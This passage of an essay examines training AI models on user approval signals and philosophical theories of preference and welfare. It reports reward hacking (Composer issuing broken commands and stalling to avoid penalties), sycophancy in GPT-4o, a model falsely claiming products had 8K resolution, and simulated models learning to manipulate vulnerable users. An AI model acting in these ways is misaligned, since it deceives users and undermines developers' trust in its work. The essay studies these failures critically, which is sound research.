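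A limit on harm suits harmlessness better than a weighted sum does, because in a sum, enough approval from the user can outweigh an injury to someone who gets nothing in return. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, just as they would the weights, and the limit works only as well as the reward model used to enforce it.

### Accepted code and purchased goods

Hearts record how a message felt. Other signals record whether people used what the model gave them. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains on such a signal. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with one key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

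0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before for the same amount of work, and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss. That is a plausible gain in helpfulness, and the reward didn't depend on charm.

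Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks, also learned to choose actions that carried no penalty, and this caused problems. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two cases of this reward hacking. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Tab avoided penalties by staying silent, which is what a programmer wants when the model can only guess, but Composer avoided them by not doing the task.

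The rewards used to train Meta's models and Composer didn't depend on whether a question was necessary. Meta's models asked too few questions because users didn't give hearts for them, while Composer asked too many because there was no penalty for asking.

Cursor corrected both faults. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get things done. In a live test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Response times also fell by 10.3%, which could partly explain the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups. The argument applies best to faults that users or developers notice. An edit with a security hole that nobody finds would stay in the code and still be rewarded.

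Acceptance is also a biased signal. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first tuned its coding assistant Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that programmers accept and keep. An early attempt at reinforcement learning instead produced long completions full of needless comments, so GitHub added a penalty for them.

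A purchase takes more commitment from the user than a keystroke. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 sessions with a shopping assistant on the Chinese retail site JD.com, all ending in a purchase. They rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for placing the purchased item high in its list of recommendations. The model ranked this item first in 41.1% of held-out sessions, up from 26.8%.

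An LLM judge also assessed whether the model's replies resolved the concerns shoppers raised in their next messages. Training on purchases barely changed this success rate, from 54.7% to 56.8%. Training on the follow-up messages instead, by a form of self-distillation, raised it to 60.1% but left the ranking score almost unchanged. Training on purchases first and then on messages gave 42.1% on the ranking measure and a 60.2% success rate in resolving concerns.

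Even the success rate is open to doubt. In one of the paper's examples, a shopper wants only clothes that can arrive the same day, and the original assistant lists sets due the next day. The trained model recommends two of the same brands and labels them eligible for express delivery, and the judge marks the concern as resolved. Unless these were different products, the assurance was welcome but false. Zhang and colleagues worked from past sessions, so no shopper bought anything from the new lists, and they didn't measure returns or regret. A purchase shows that someone wanted an item enough to pay for it before using it.

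### When a reaction tracks helpfulness

A favourable reaction is evidence of helpfulness only if people react more favourably to good answers than to bad ones. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are correct. If users can test the answers, they might accept 70% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, and about 97% of accepted answers would be correct. If users can't tell the difference and accept 60% of both, 80% of accepted answers would be correct, the same share as before, so acceptance would be no evidence of correctness. If the wrong answers sound more confident, users might accept 70% of those and only 50% of the correct ones. The share would then fall to 74%, and training the model on acceptance would teach it to give more wrong answers.

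Annotators face the same difficulty. Bai's team tested their reward models on a question about how US presidential elections work. One answer admitted ignorance, and the other was a polished account that gave the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The reward models scored the polished answer much higher. The researchers had written that answer themselves, and it may have looked unlike anything in the training data, but the result shows that a reward model can score a fluent, wrong answer above an honest one.

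Users have an advantage over annotators when they go on to use the answer. A programmer who runs code finds out whether it works, which an annotator may not be able to tell from reading it. Feedback given before the code runs lacks this advantage. Code often fails visibly, but the harm from bad medical or legal advice may take months to appear, and the user may never connect it with the chatbot. Feedback should therefore be most useful where users can check an answer soon and have a reason to do so, and where the developer waits for the result before collecting it.

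Even if users check a model's answers more carefully, their feedback won't make the model more harmless. A man who asks a model how to read his partner's messages can find out within minutes whether the instructions work, so his thanks would be accurate evidence that they did. Training on that evidence would make the model better at helping people like him, while his partner, who has the strongest reason to object, leaves no feedback.

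## Approval and the user's own good

The man who reads his partner's messages gets what he wants at her expense, which contradicts the part of premise 3 about other people. Premise 3 also says that what users prefer is good for the users themselves, and this can be false even when nobody else is involved. For example, praise for a weak business plan pleases the person who wrote it but may lead them to lose their savings. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well, but most experiments on approval look for signs of harm that few philosophers would dispute, such as buying a product that lacks the one feature the buyer needed.

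### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered users. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the existing rewards. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

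Before its release, the new model generally did well in offline evaluations, including those of its behaviour. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, and the results suggested that they liked it. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people use the product. The only warning came from expert testers who chat with each new model. Some of them thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks included no test for it. The company weighed the users' approval against the testers' vague unease and chose to launch.

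The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions because of what it had seen in its monitoring, which included user feedback. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

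OpenAI's explanation became more cautious within the week. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the longer account of 2 May, it gave an "early assessment" that several changes may have combined to cause the problem by weakening the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Neither account compares versions trained with and without the thumbs reward, so it isn't possible to tell from them how much of the flattery came from users' ratings.

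The OpenAI case is better evidence about testing. The A/B test and the new reward both relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to please people would score well on both, whether or not it helped them, so the good test result did little to confirm that the training had worked. However, user feedback also helped expose the problem once many more people had the model. OpenAI doesn't say which signals convinced it.

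OpenAI promised to let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It had been slow to recognise how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

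Users remained attached to GPT-4o after the rollback. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, many users protested, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, again despite protests. Many of these users had used the model for months, and they were not defending the withdrawn update. Their wish to keep the model was better considered than a thumbs-up, but whether it was good for them depends on why they wanted it.

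### Three reasons to approve of something harmful

Suppose the user with the weak business plan gives the chatbot's praise a thumbs-up. Her approval may not reflect her own good. She may want a sound plan and, not knowing that hers is weak, take the praise as evidence that it is sound. Her momentary and considered wishes may also differ, if she enjoys the encouragement tonight but would say on any other day that she wanted a tough critic. Or the conversation may have changed her wishes, if she came for advice on a side business and wants to quit her job after an hour of praise.

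The thumbs-up looks the same in each case, but the remedy depends on why she gave it. If she lacked information, her rating will change once she sees how the business does. If she was enjoying the moment, asking her again the next morning may be enough. If the conversation changed what she wants, neither remedy is reliable, because she will judge the praise by her new outlook.

### Missing information

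In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied missing information in a simulated shop. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see which products have it. The outcome scores 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the feature. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

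A customer who rates the chatbot before the product arrives can only rate what they expect. Suppose a purchase is worth 1 if the television is 8K and −1 if it isn't, and the only television on offer has a 20% chance of being 8K. A customer who knows this expects 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 from buying it, so they don't. If the chatbot makes them 95% sure that it is 8K, they expect 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, so they buy it and leave happy, although the average result is still −0.6. Training on immediate ratings rewards the chatbot for raising the customer's expectations, which it can do with a false claim as well as with a good product.

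To address this, Liang and colleagues reveal the outcome before asking for the rating. Waiting for real purchases would be slow, and exposing people to bad ones could be unethical, so they use a language model to simulate what the customer does and what happens next. The simulation may be wrong about the world, but it doesn't rely on the chatbot's description of the product, so the chatbot can't get a better rating by misdescribing it.

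The researchers trained small open models with both kinds of rating, using a larger language model as the customer. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the outcome score fell below zero. In one example, the model told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. The researchers then recruited 200 people, half to shop with one trained model and half with another.

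| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from decisions to return the item | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings did not distinguish the two models, since the gap of 0.05 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.14. Anyone choosing between the models based on those ratings would have had no reason to avoid the one that left people worse off than if they had bought nothing.

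The experiment makes hindsight unusually easy. The researchers told participants what they needed, and the truth was in a table and came out within minutes. The participants also risked no money of their own. Another weakness of the design, which would matter in real use, is that people who bought nothing learned nothing more. A customer who is talked out of a good purchase by a chatbot never finds out what they missed, so they have no reason to lower their later rating. The same would be true of someone a chatbot discourages from seeing a doctor or applying for a job.

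### Momentary and considered wishes

Someone can know exactly what they are getting and still wish they didn't want it. The best measurements of this come from social media, where companies have long ranked posts by what people click on, reply to and linger over. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared that ranking with what people said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts the site's algorithm chose for them, and the researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order, without being told which list each came from.

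In Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the site. Yet participants liked its choices only 0.06 standard deviations more than the newest posts, and they liked its political choices 0.18 standard deviations less. The political posts it chose expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological list, and they made readers angrier. The researchers had expected the algorithm's choices to make people happier and less angry, since people who feel good should come back. Readers reported slightly more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

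Milli and colleagues then built a third list from the ten posts each reader had rated most highly. It contained less anger and less hostility between political groups, mainly because it dropped posts from the reader's opponents and hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. So even a considered preference can favour a one-sided selection of posts, which may be bad for the reader and is probably bad for others. The researchers had only about 20 posts per reader to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. A larger pool might have included civil posts from opponents that readers would have liked.

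A similar gap appears in conversations with chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might undermine people's control over their own lives. Automatic classifiers looked for the risk that a user would form false beliefs, leave moral judgments to Claude, or let it make personal decisions. A typical example of the last is someone who asks Claude for every message in a romance, including the emoji and how many hours to wait before replying.

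Severe cases were rare. *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a summary posted online, reports that they occurred in roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject, and that most involved people who repeatedly sought Claude's guidance. The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Across subjects, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds were more likely to get a thumbs-up than the average conversation.

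The ratings were much lower when people had acted on Claude's advice and reported back. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent partners, relatives and former partners messages that Claude had drafted, and many regretted it. Some wrote that "it wasn't me", or that they should have trusted their own intuition. This fits the idea that approval at the time can differ from approval on reflection, but the ratings were lower partly because the classifiers often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. The ratings also can't show whether users would have preferred an answer that left the decision to them, because nobody offered them one.

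### When the conversation changes the wish

Regret was much less common among people who had come to believe something false. About 50 users in the same study had adopted conspiracy theories or other delusions that Claude had endorsed, and had acted on them, for example by ending relationships or preparing public announcements. Most still believed them. Conversations of this kind received above-average ratings. Asking these people again, or waiting for the consequences, would bring more approval, because they interpret the consequences in light of what they believe.

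An early simulation suggests that training on approval can teach models to manipulate users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

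That pattern is hard to detect from averages. If manipulation raises approval among the vulnerable 2% from 50% to 100%, overall approval rises by one percentage point, which a developer would take as a small improvement. Reading a sample of transcripts may not help either, because a random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including none of the vulnerable ones. Real people are less predictable than the simulated users in the experiment, so it shows what such training can do under favourable conditions but doesn't measure how often manipulation happens in products.

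The effect of agreement on ordinary people is better documented. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in the place of someone who had posted about a quarrel on Reddit and whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, everyone rated how far they were in the right, how willing they were to repair the relationship (by apologising, for example), and how good the response was. The table gives the estimated effect of the agreeable response on seven-point scales.

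| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair | Quality of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the tone of the reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined quarrel, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

People who received the agreeable response also trusted its source more and were about 13% more willing to return to it. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received a response that disagreed with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an agreeable one. Labelling the response as AI-written lowered people's trust in it but not its effect on their judgment. The researchers added the second experiment after the first version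 of their paper. It largely replicates the first experiment, but the same team ran it using the same quarrels.

For the live chat, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. These instructions appear in the first version of the paper, released under the same title. Without a neutral chatbot, the results don't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from condemnation. The researchers explain that they left one out because people often took "neutral" replies as agreement. Nobody knows who was at fault in the live conflicts either, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined quarrels give better evidence that agreement misled people, if one accepts Reddit's verdict on who was at fault.

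The difference in quality ratings is also fairly small. In the live chat, the agreeable responses scored about 9% higher, which implies that people gave even the condemning chatbot about 5 out of 7. Most of them could evidently value a response they didn't enjoy. But training a model to score higher will reinforce even a small advantage if it is consistent, and can keep reinforcing it over many rounds.

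Whether this counts as changing a wish depends on the person. If someone wants most of all to keep a friendship and now wrongly thinks an apology is unnecessary, they have been misinformed about how to get what they want. But if they used to care about the friend's feelings and now care only about winning the argument, what they want has changed. The questions in these experiments can't be used to distinguish the two cases. The agreeable responses mentioned the other person and their point of view significantly less often, which could have either effect.

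The protests over GPT-4o are equally ambiguous. A lonely user who keeps a chatbot because it helps them through bad evenings may be the best judge of its value. But if months of constant agreement from the chatbot have made human company seem disappointing by comparison, the chatbot has partly created the user's wish to keep it.

### Later ratings, return visits and separate tests

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could mean asking people later what they thought of an answer, or counting how many of them come back. Only the first has support as a remedy for misleading approval. Liang's team found that informed ratings separated a useful model from a deceptive one. Return visits can mislead in the same way as approval. Cheng's participants were more willing to return to the chatbot that took their side, and Twitter's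 algorithm kept people on the site longer even though they liked the political posts it selected less than those in the chronological list. Meta chose hearts as a training signal partly because they were associated with return visits, but helpfulness still fell.

Developers can still use behaviour as feedback if they first check what it indicates. Milli and colleagues describe an earlier method that counts passive engagement only to the extent that it predicts what people say they value. Similarly, a chatbot company could ask a random sample of users, a week after they received advice, whether it had helped, and then learn which immediate reactions predict a yes. This would address reactions based on missing information or a passing mood. It would not detect whether the user's wishes had changed in the meantime, because it treats the later answer as the standard.

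Training on one kind of problem does not reliably fix another. Liang and colleagues tested the models they had trained on shopping with a general benchmark for trustworthiness. Hindsight training raised the average score for avoiding invented facts from 0.44 to 0.50, but the sycophancy score, where lower is better, fell only from 0.685 to 0.667.

Another remedy is to test for sycophancy directly, without asking users whether they liked the answer. Cheng's team gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed the user's action in 47% of responses to statements describing deceptive, illegal or otherwise harmful conduct. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may perform differently.

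Every poster in the Reddit set was in the wrong, so a model that condemned everyone would get a perfect score. A developer who trained a model on these posts would need to add an equal number from people who had done nothing wrong. In the set of harmful statements and a third set of general questions, the researchers counted only responses that explicitly approved or disapproved, because human annotators couldn't reliably distinguish implicit approval from neutrality. For the general questions, this left a median of 885 of 3,027 responses per model. A model could therefore pass by avoiding explicit verdicts while still helping users do whatever they had planned.

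Judgments by annotators may not solve the problem either. *Who's in Charge?* used Claude to write 3,600 conversations that invited an assistant to take over a user's judgment, and kept the 360 most likely to succeed. Claude then wrote up to 32 replies to each, and a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers chose the best. Choosing from more replies barely changed how often the chosen reply took over the user's judgment. The reward model therefore did little to discourage this behaviour, though users' raw thumbs-up ratings might have encouraged it. The language model that graded the replies was unreliable, and sometimes graded identical advice differently because one version added "but you know best".

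### The charge of paternalism

All these remedies can be criticised as paternalistic. If adults say they like an answer, a company that trains its model to give a different one seems to be replacing their judgment of what is good for them with its own. Cheng's team relied on strangers to decide who should apologise. OpenAI decided to remove flattery that many users had enjoyed, and later to remove their access to GPT-4o. People often choose flattering friends and indulgent novels, and few would want a company to stop them.

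The objection is weakest when the user lacks information. Someone who asks for an 8K television and gets a true answer instead of a pleasing one has received what they asked for. Only a developer who trained on the first rating would have overridden their wishes. Users who receive sycophantic advice often lack information too. Cheng and colleagues found that people frequently called the agreeable chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". They valued an independent opinion and believed they were getting one. A developer has much less reason to refuse a user who knowingly asks for a pep talk.

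Warmth can also be separated from agreement. In the first of Cheng's experiments, the assistant's verdict affected how far people felt in the right and how willing they were to apologise, but a friendly tone had no significant effect on either. A developer could therefore let people choose a warm, blunt or playful assistant without letting them unknowingly choose one that misjudges their quarrels. OpenAI proposed several default personalities because no single manner could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

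When a user's momentary and considered wishes differ, the developer can let the user decide which should count. Someone who turns on a "be critical" setting on Monday has authorised criticism on Friday, even if they dislike it when it comes. Following the setting respects their choice more than following each reaction would, provided they can change it back. Developers still have to set a default for users who haven't chosen, and training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is one such default. It gives priority to users' judgment in the seconds after reading, without asking them whether that is the judgment they want to count.

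*Who's in Charge?* takes the worry about paternalism seriously, warning that an assistant that substitutes its own values for the user's, however well meant, would take away the control the paper defends. It doesn't regard deference as harmful in itself, since adults sometimes choose to let others decide for them. It favors an assistant that helps people work out what they value, but makes an exception for people in acute crisis, whose immediate safety should come first. That exception requires someone to decide when a crisis is acute enough.

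The objection is hardest to answer when the conversation has changed what the user wants. If the woman with the business plan now wants to quit her job, a developer who discourages her is favoring what she wanted last week over what she wants today. People also change their minds for good reasons after talking to someone, and they would not want a company to protect their earlier opinions. Her new wish deserves more respect if she learned something true about her market than if the chatbot repeatedly called her a genius. By reading the conversation, a developer can assess what changed her mind, but her approval before or after the change won't show this.

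## Whether satisfying preferences is what matters

The charge of paternalism assumes that people's own preferences are the right measure of what is good for them. Premise 3 makes the same assumption when it treats what users prefer as good for them. Philosophers and economists disputed this assumption long before chatbots, as a question about welfare, or how well a person's life goes for that person.

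*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of theory about what makes people well off. Mental state theories hold that people are well off when they have certain experiences, such as pleasure. Objective list theories hold that they are well off when they have certain goods, such as health, education and friendship, whether or not they want them. Preference satisfaction theories hold that they are well off when they get what they prefer.

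In preference theories, a preference is satisfied when the preferred state of affairs comes about, even if the person feels nothing or never hears of it. If the woman with the business plan wants a sound plan, praise for a weak one doesn't satisfy that preference, however pleased she is. So even if preference theories are right, a thumbs-up is at best indirect evidence that someone is better off.

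### The case for preferences

*Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) reprints a well-known defence of preferences by the economist John Harsanyi. Under his principle of "preference autonomy", a person's own wants are the ultimate criterion of what is good or bad for that person. He thought the rival standards were arbitrary. People don't pursue only pleasure, he argued, since someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants to please the friend. And if people don't devote their lives to art, science and friendship, it is hard to prove that they should.

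Harsanyi thought that only some wants deserve to be satisfied. He distinguished "manifest" preferences, which people show in their behaviour, from "true" ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a fit state to choose. In his view, a want is bad for someone only if it conflicts with that person's own deeper preferences.

Harsanyi also excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the preferences that society should satisfy, arguing that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help them hurt another. This exclusion doesn't follow from preference autonomy, because a malicious person may be well informed. He therefore needed a separate principle for the part of premise 3 that concerns other people.

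Harsanyi also used different evidence than a chatbot company does to judge how strongly someone wants something. He looked at the risks people would take, and gave the example of someone who risks his life to escape a government that has barred him from university. A thumbs-up takes one click, so the company can't tell from it whether a user wants something that strongly or only likes it for the moment.

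Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, defend a weaker view. They deny that welfare is preference satisfaction, because people often want things for others' sake and false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them. But when people pursue their own interests and judge them reasonably well, their preferences are good evidence of what benefits them, whichever theory of welfare is true. A programmer who runs some code and keeps it meets both conditions, while the woman with the business plan pursues her own interests but judges them badly.

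Sarch (2015) objects that self-interested preferences still have to be shown to be reliable enough evidence, or at least the best available. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, shoppers' ratings became good evidence only after the shoppers learned what they had bought.

### Wants that seem to do people no good

Ill-informed preferences are the easiest problem for preference theories to handle. A customer might want a particular television only because she wrongly believes it has 8K resolution. If she buys it, she gets the television she wanted but not the resolution, which mattered more to her. A defender of the theory can therefore explain her loss using only her actual preferences.

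In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Many people say they would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to write the novel, not just feel as if they were writing it. Someone who thinks that only experiences matter can reply that people refuse because they distrust the machine or cling to the life they know. If the refusals are sincere, they favour preference theories over mental state theories. They also give us a reason not to measure welfare by approval, which records how an answer seemed to the user. But preference theories have a difficulty too, because they imply that someone who understood the machine and still wanted to plug in would be better off inside it.

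Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), describes an offer to addict you to a drug that gives no pleasure. You would wake every morning with an intense desire for an injection. The desire would become painful if you ignored it, but you would have a lifetime's supply and could satisfy it at once. If welfare were the total of satisfied desires, weighted by their strength, the addiction would improve your life by adding one strong, satisfied desire a day. Hardly anyone would accept the offer. Parfit would therefore count only "global" preferences, which are about how one's life goes as a whole, and most people would prefer a life without the addiction. Harsanyi later took a different approach, which the economist Ng describes as requiring informed preferences to be genuine and excluding "spurious" ones, such as those behind compulsive behaviour.

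A chatbot that made a user crave reassurance and then supplied it would closely match Parfit's example. Each reassurance might earn a thumbs-up, so the number of thumbs-ups would grow with the craving. The company could learn her global preference only by asking whether she wanted the habit at all.

People may also lower their wants to match what they can get. Jon Elster's chapter in Sen and Williams's collection discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Judged by his preferences, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, although he dislikes them only because he can't reach them. Sen and Williams add that people under an oppressive regime may not have the courage to desire freedom. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes women in India who had come to see abuse or unequal pay as part of a woman's lot.

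Defenders can reply that some adaptation is harmless. Someone who moves to a cold city and learns to love skiing has lost nothing. Elster himself separates wants that people deliberately reshape from those that shift without their noticing. Outsiders who dismiss poor people's stated wants as "adapted" may also be substituting their own preferences. But adaptation could easily affect user feedback. Users who have learned that a chatbot handles their language badly may stop complaining and thank it for mediocre answers, and their ratings would then look like those of people it serves well.

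Finally, people want some things that have little to do with their own lives. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a serious illness and strongly wanting her to recover. She does, long after he has forgotten her, and he never finds out. He got what he wanted, but it is hard to believe that this made his life better. The usual reply is to count only preferences about one's own life. But it is unclear which preferences those are, since a parent's wish for a child to do well is about both lives.

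Preferences about strangers can also be meddlesome. Sen and Williams describe Mr A, who doesn't want to read a certain book and wants even more strongly that Ms B not read it. His weaker preference may deserve more weight because it concerns his own reading. A user who marks an answer down because he thinks nobody should be told such things is in a similar position to Mr A, and his rating is weak evidence about his own good.

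### Better-informed selves

Most of these difficulties shrink if the preferences that count are those people would have with better information. The philosopher Peter Railton, in "Moral Realism" (1986), gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would choose clear fluids for himself in his actual condition. The informed Lonnie has to choose for the actual one because, if he weren't thirsty himself, he might want nothing, which would be useless as advice.

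David Sobel argued in 1994 that no one can compare whole lives in this way from a single vantage point. To compare them fairly, the informed self would need to know what each life is like from the inside, and some lives feel as they do partly because of what the person living them doesn't know. Someone who remembers being a film star can't experience village life as a person who has never seen a film does. Erasing the memory between lives would remove this obstacle, but someone would still have to recall all of them at the end and choose, and it isn't obvious why that person's tastes should settle the matter. Fumagalli cites related objections by Don Loeb and Connie Rosati, who doubt that an informed self so unlike the actual person has any authority over what is good for that person.

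Fumagalli considers it untenable to require "ideal" preferences, which, like Harsanyi's true ones, depend on complete information and perfect reasoning. He asks instead for "informed" preferences, which require only accurate information and considered judgment about the options at hand. A user choosing between two drafts of a letter can meet this standard, but someone deciding whether to spend the next ten years with a chatbot as a companion is closer to comparing whole lives.

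The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object even to the modest standard. They say that economists who "correct" people's choices write as if each person had an inner rational agent whose consistent preferences are hidden by psychological error. They argue that psychology gives no general reason to believe such an agent exists, and that if it is only hypothetical, its preferences may have little to do with the actual person's welfare.

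Fumagalli replies that the corrections don't need an inner agent, and points to a method by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, in which one option is better for a person than another only if they never choose the second when the first is available. If their choices vary with irrelevant circumstances, the method can't rank the options, unless some of the choices rest on a demonstrable mistake about them. Suppose the woman with the business plan picks a blunt review every morning and a flattering one every night. The method can't rank the two reviews. But if she picked the flattering review only because she thought it was more accurate, those choices are excluded and the blunt review is better for her. Many participants in Cheng's experiments called the agreeable chatbot "objective", and may have been making this mistake.

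This reply rebuts the charge of inventing an inner agent, but it leaves open many questions that preference training settles anyway. Suppose a user picks a short answer over a thorough one, the thorough one over a friendly one, and the friendly one over the short one, each 80% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula can't represent circular preferences, so its best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts even odds for every pair. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) recommends agreeing on consistency rules in advance, and cites a procedure that prevents circular preferences by inferring some comparisons from the user's earlier choices. In this example, the procedure could rank the short answer first, second or last, depending on which two comparisons the user made first.

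Making preferences consistent and well informed also does not restrict what people aim for. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) agrees with David Hume that a fully informed and logical person can pursue any end, including one that harms himself or others. Some philosophers think that reason also rules out worthless ends, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass, but Gabriel notes that they disagree about which ends are worthless.

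Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", takes idealisation furthest. He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up closer together. The AI would act only where those extrapolated wishes agree. This avoids locking in today's errors, but nobody can observe those wishes, so nobody could check whether the AI had extrapolated them correctly.

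The more idealised the preference, the less a user's reaction alone can show about it. Gabriel observes that a developer who aims at informed preferences has to apply a corrective filter to the preferences people display, and the filter can't come from those same preferences. Feedback is still evidence, and some of the correction is feasible. Fumagalli notes that economists test whether people have understood a choice by asking them factual questions about it. A company could likewise ask a user what a piece of code will delete before counting her thumbs-up.

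### Wanting and valuing

Someone can be fully informed about cigarettes, want one, and wish that they didn't. Harry Frankfurt, in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), calls this wish a second-order desire, meaning a desire about another desire. He contrasts an addict who hates his craving and struggles against it with one who has no view about his craving. Both take the drug, so their behaviour looks the same, but only the first acts against his second-order desire.

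Frankfurt's distinction explains why a "be critical" setting can represent a user better than her reactions to each answer, but it doesn't show that second-order desires always deserve priority. Someone raised to be ashamed of idleness may wish she never wanted a day off, and her wish for rest may be the better guide. Gary Watson, in "Free Agency" (1975), therefore tied what people value to what they judge to be good. A squash player who has just lost may feel an urge to hit his opponent with the racket but see nothing good in doing it.

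In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people build their preferences out of their values. Values such as honesty, health or humour have more content than preferences, because they both describe and evaluate things, while a preference only ranks one option above another. In their model, people evaluate the options by several values, weigh the results against each other as far as they can, and then choose.

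A vote records which answer a user preferred, but not why. Suppose two patients both prefer the same answer about a diagnosis, one because it is frank and the other because it is short. Their next questions may call for opposite answers, but their votes are identical, so a model trained on those votes can't learn the difference. Written complaints are more informative, since one like "you're hiding the bad news from me" shows that the patient values frankness.

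People sometimes can't weigh two options against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom. The person may prefer neither country without being indifferent between them. If they were indifferent, a small bonus added to either country would settle the choice, but it may not. A reward model gives every option a number, so it must treat such a choice as either a tie or a preference.

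### Six targets for one request
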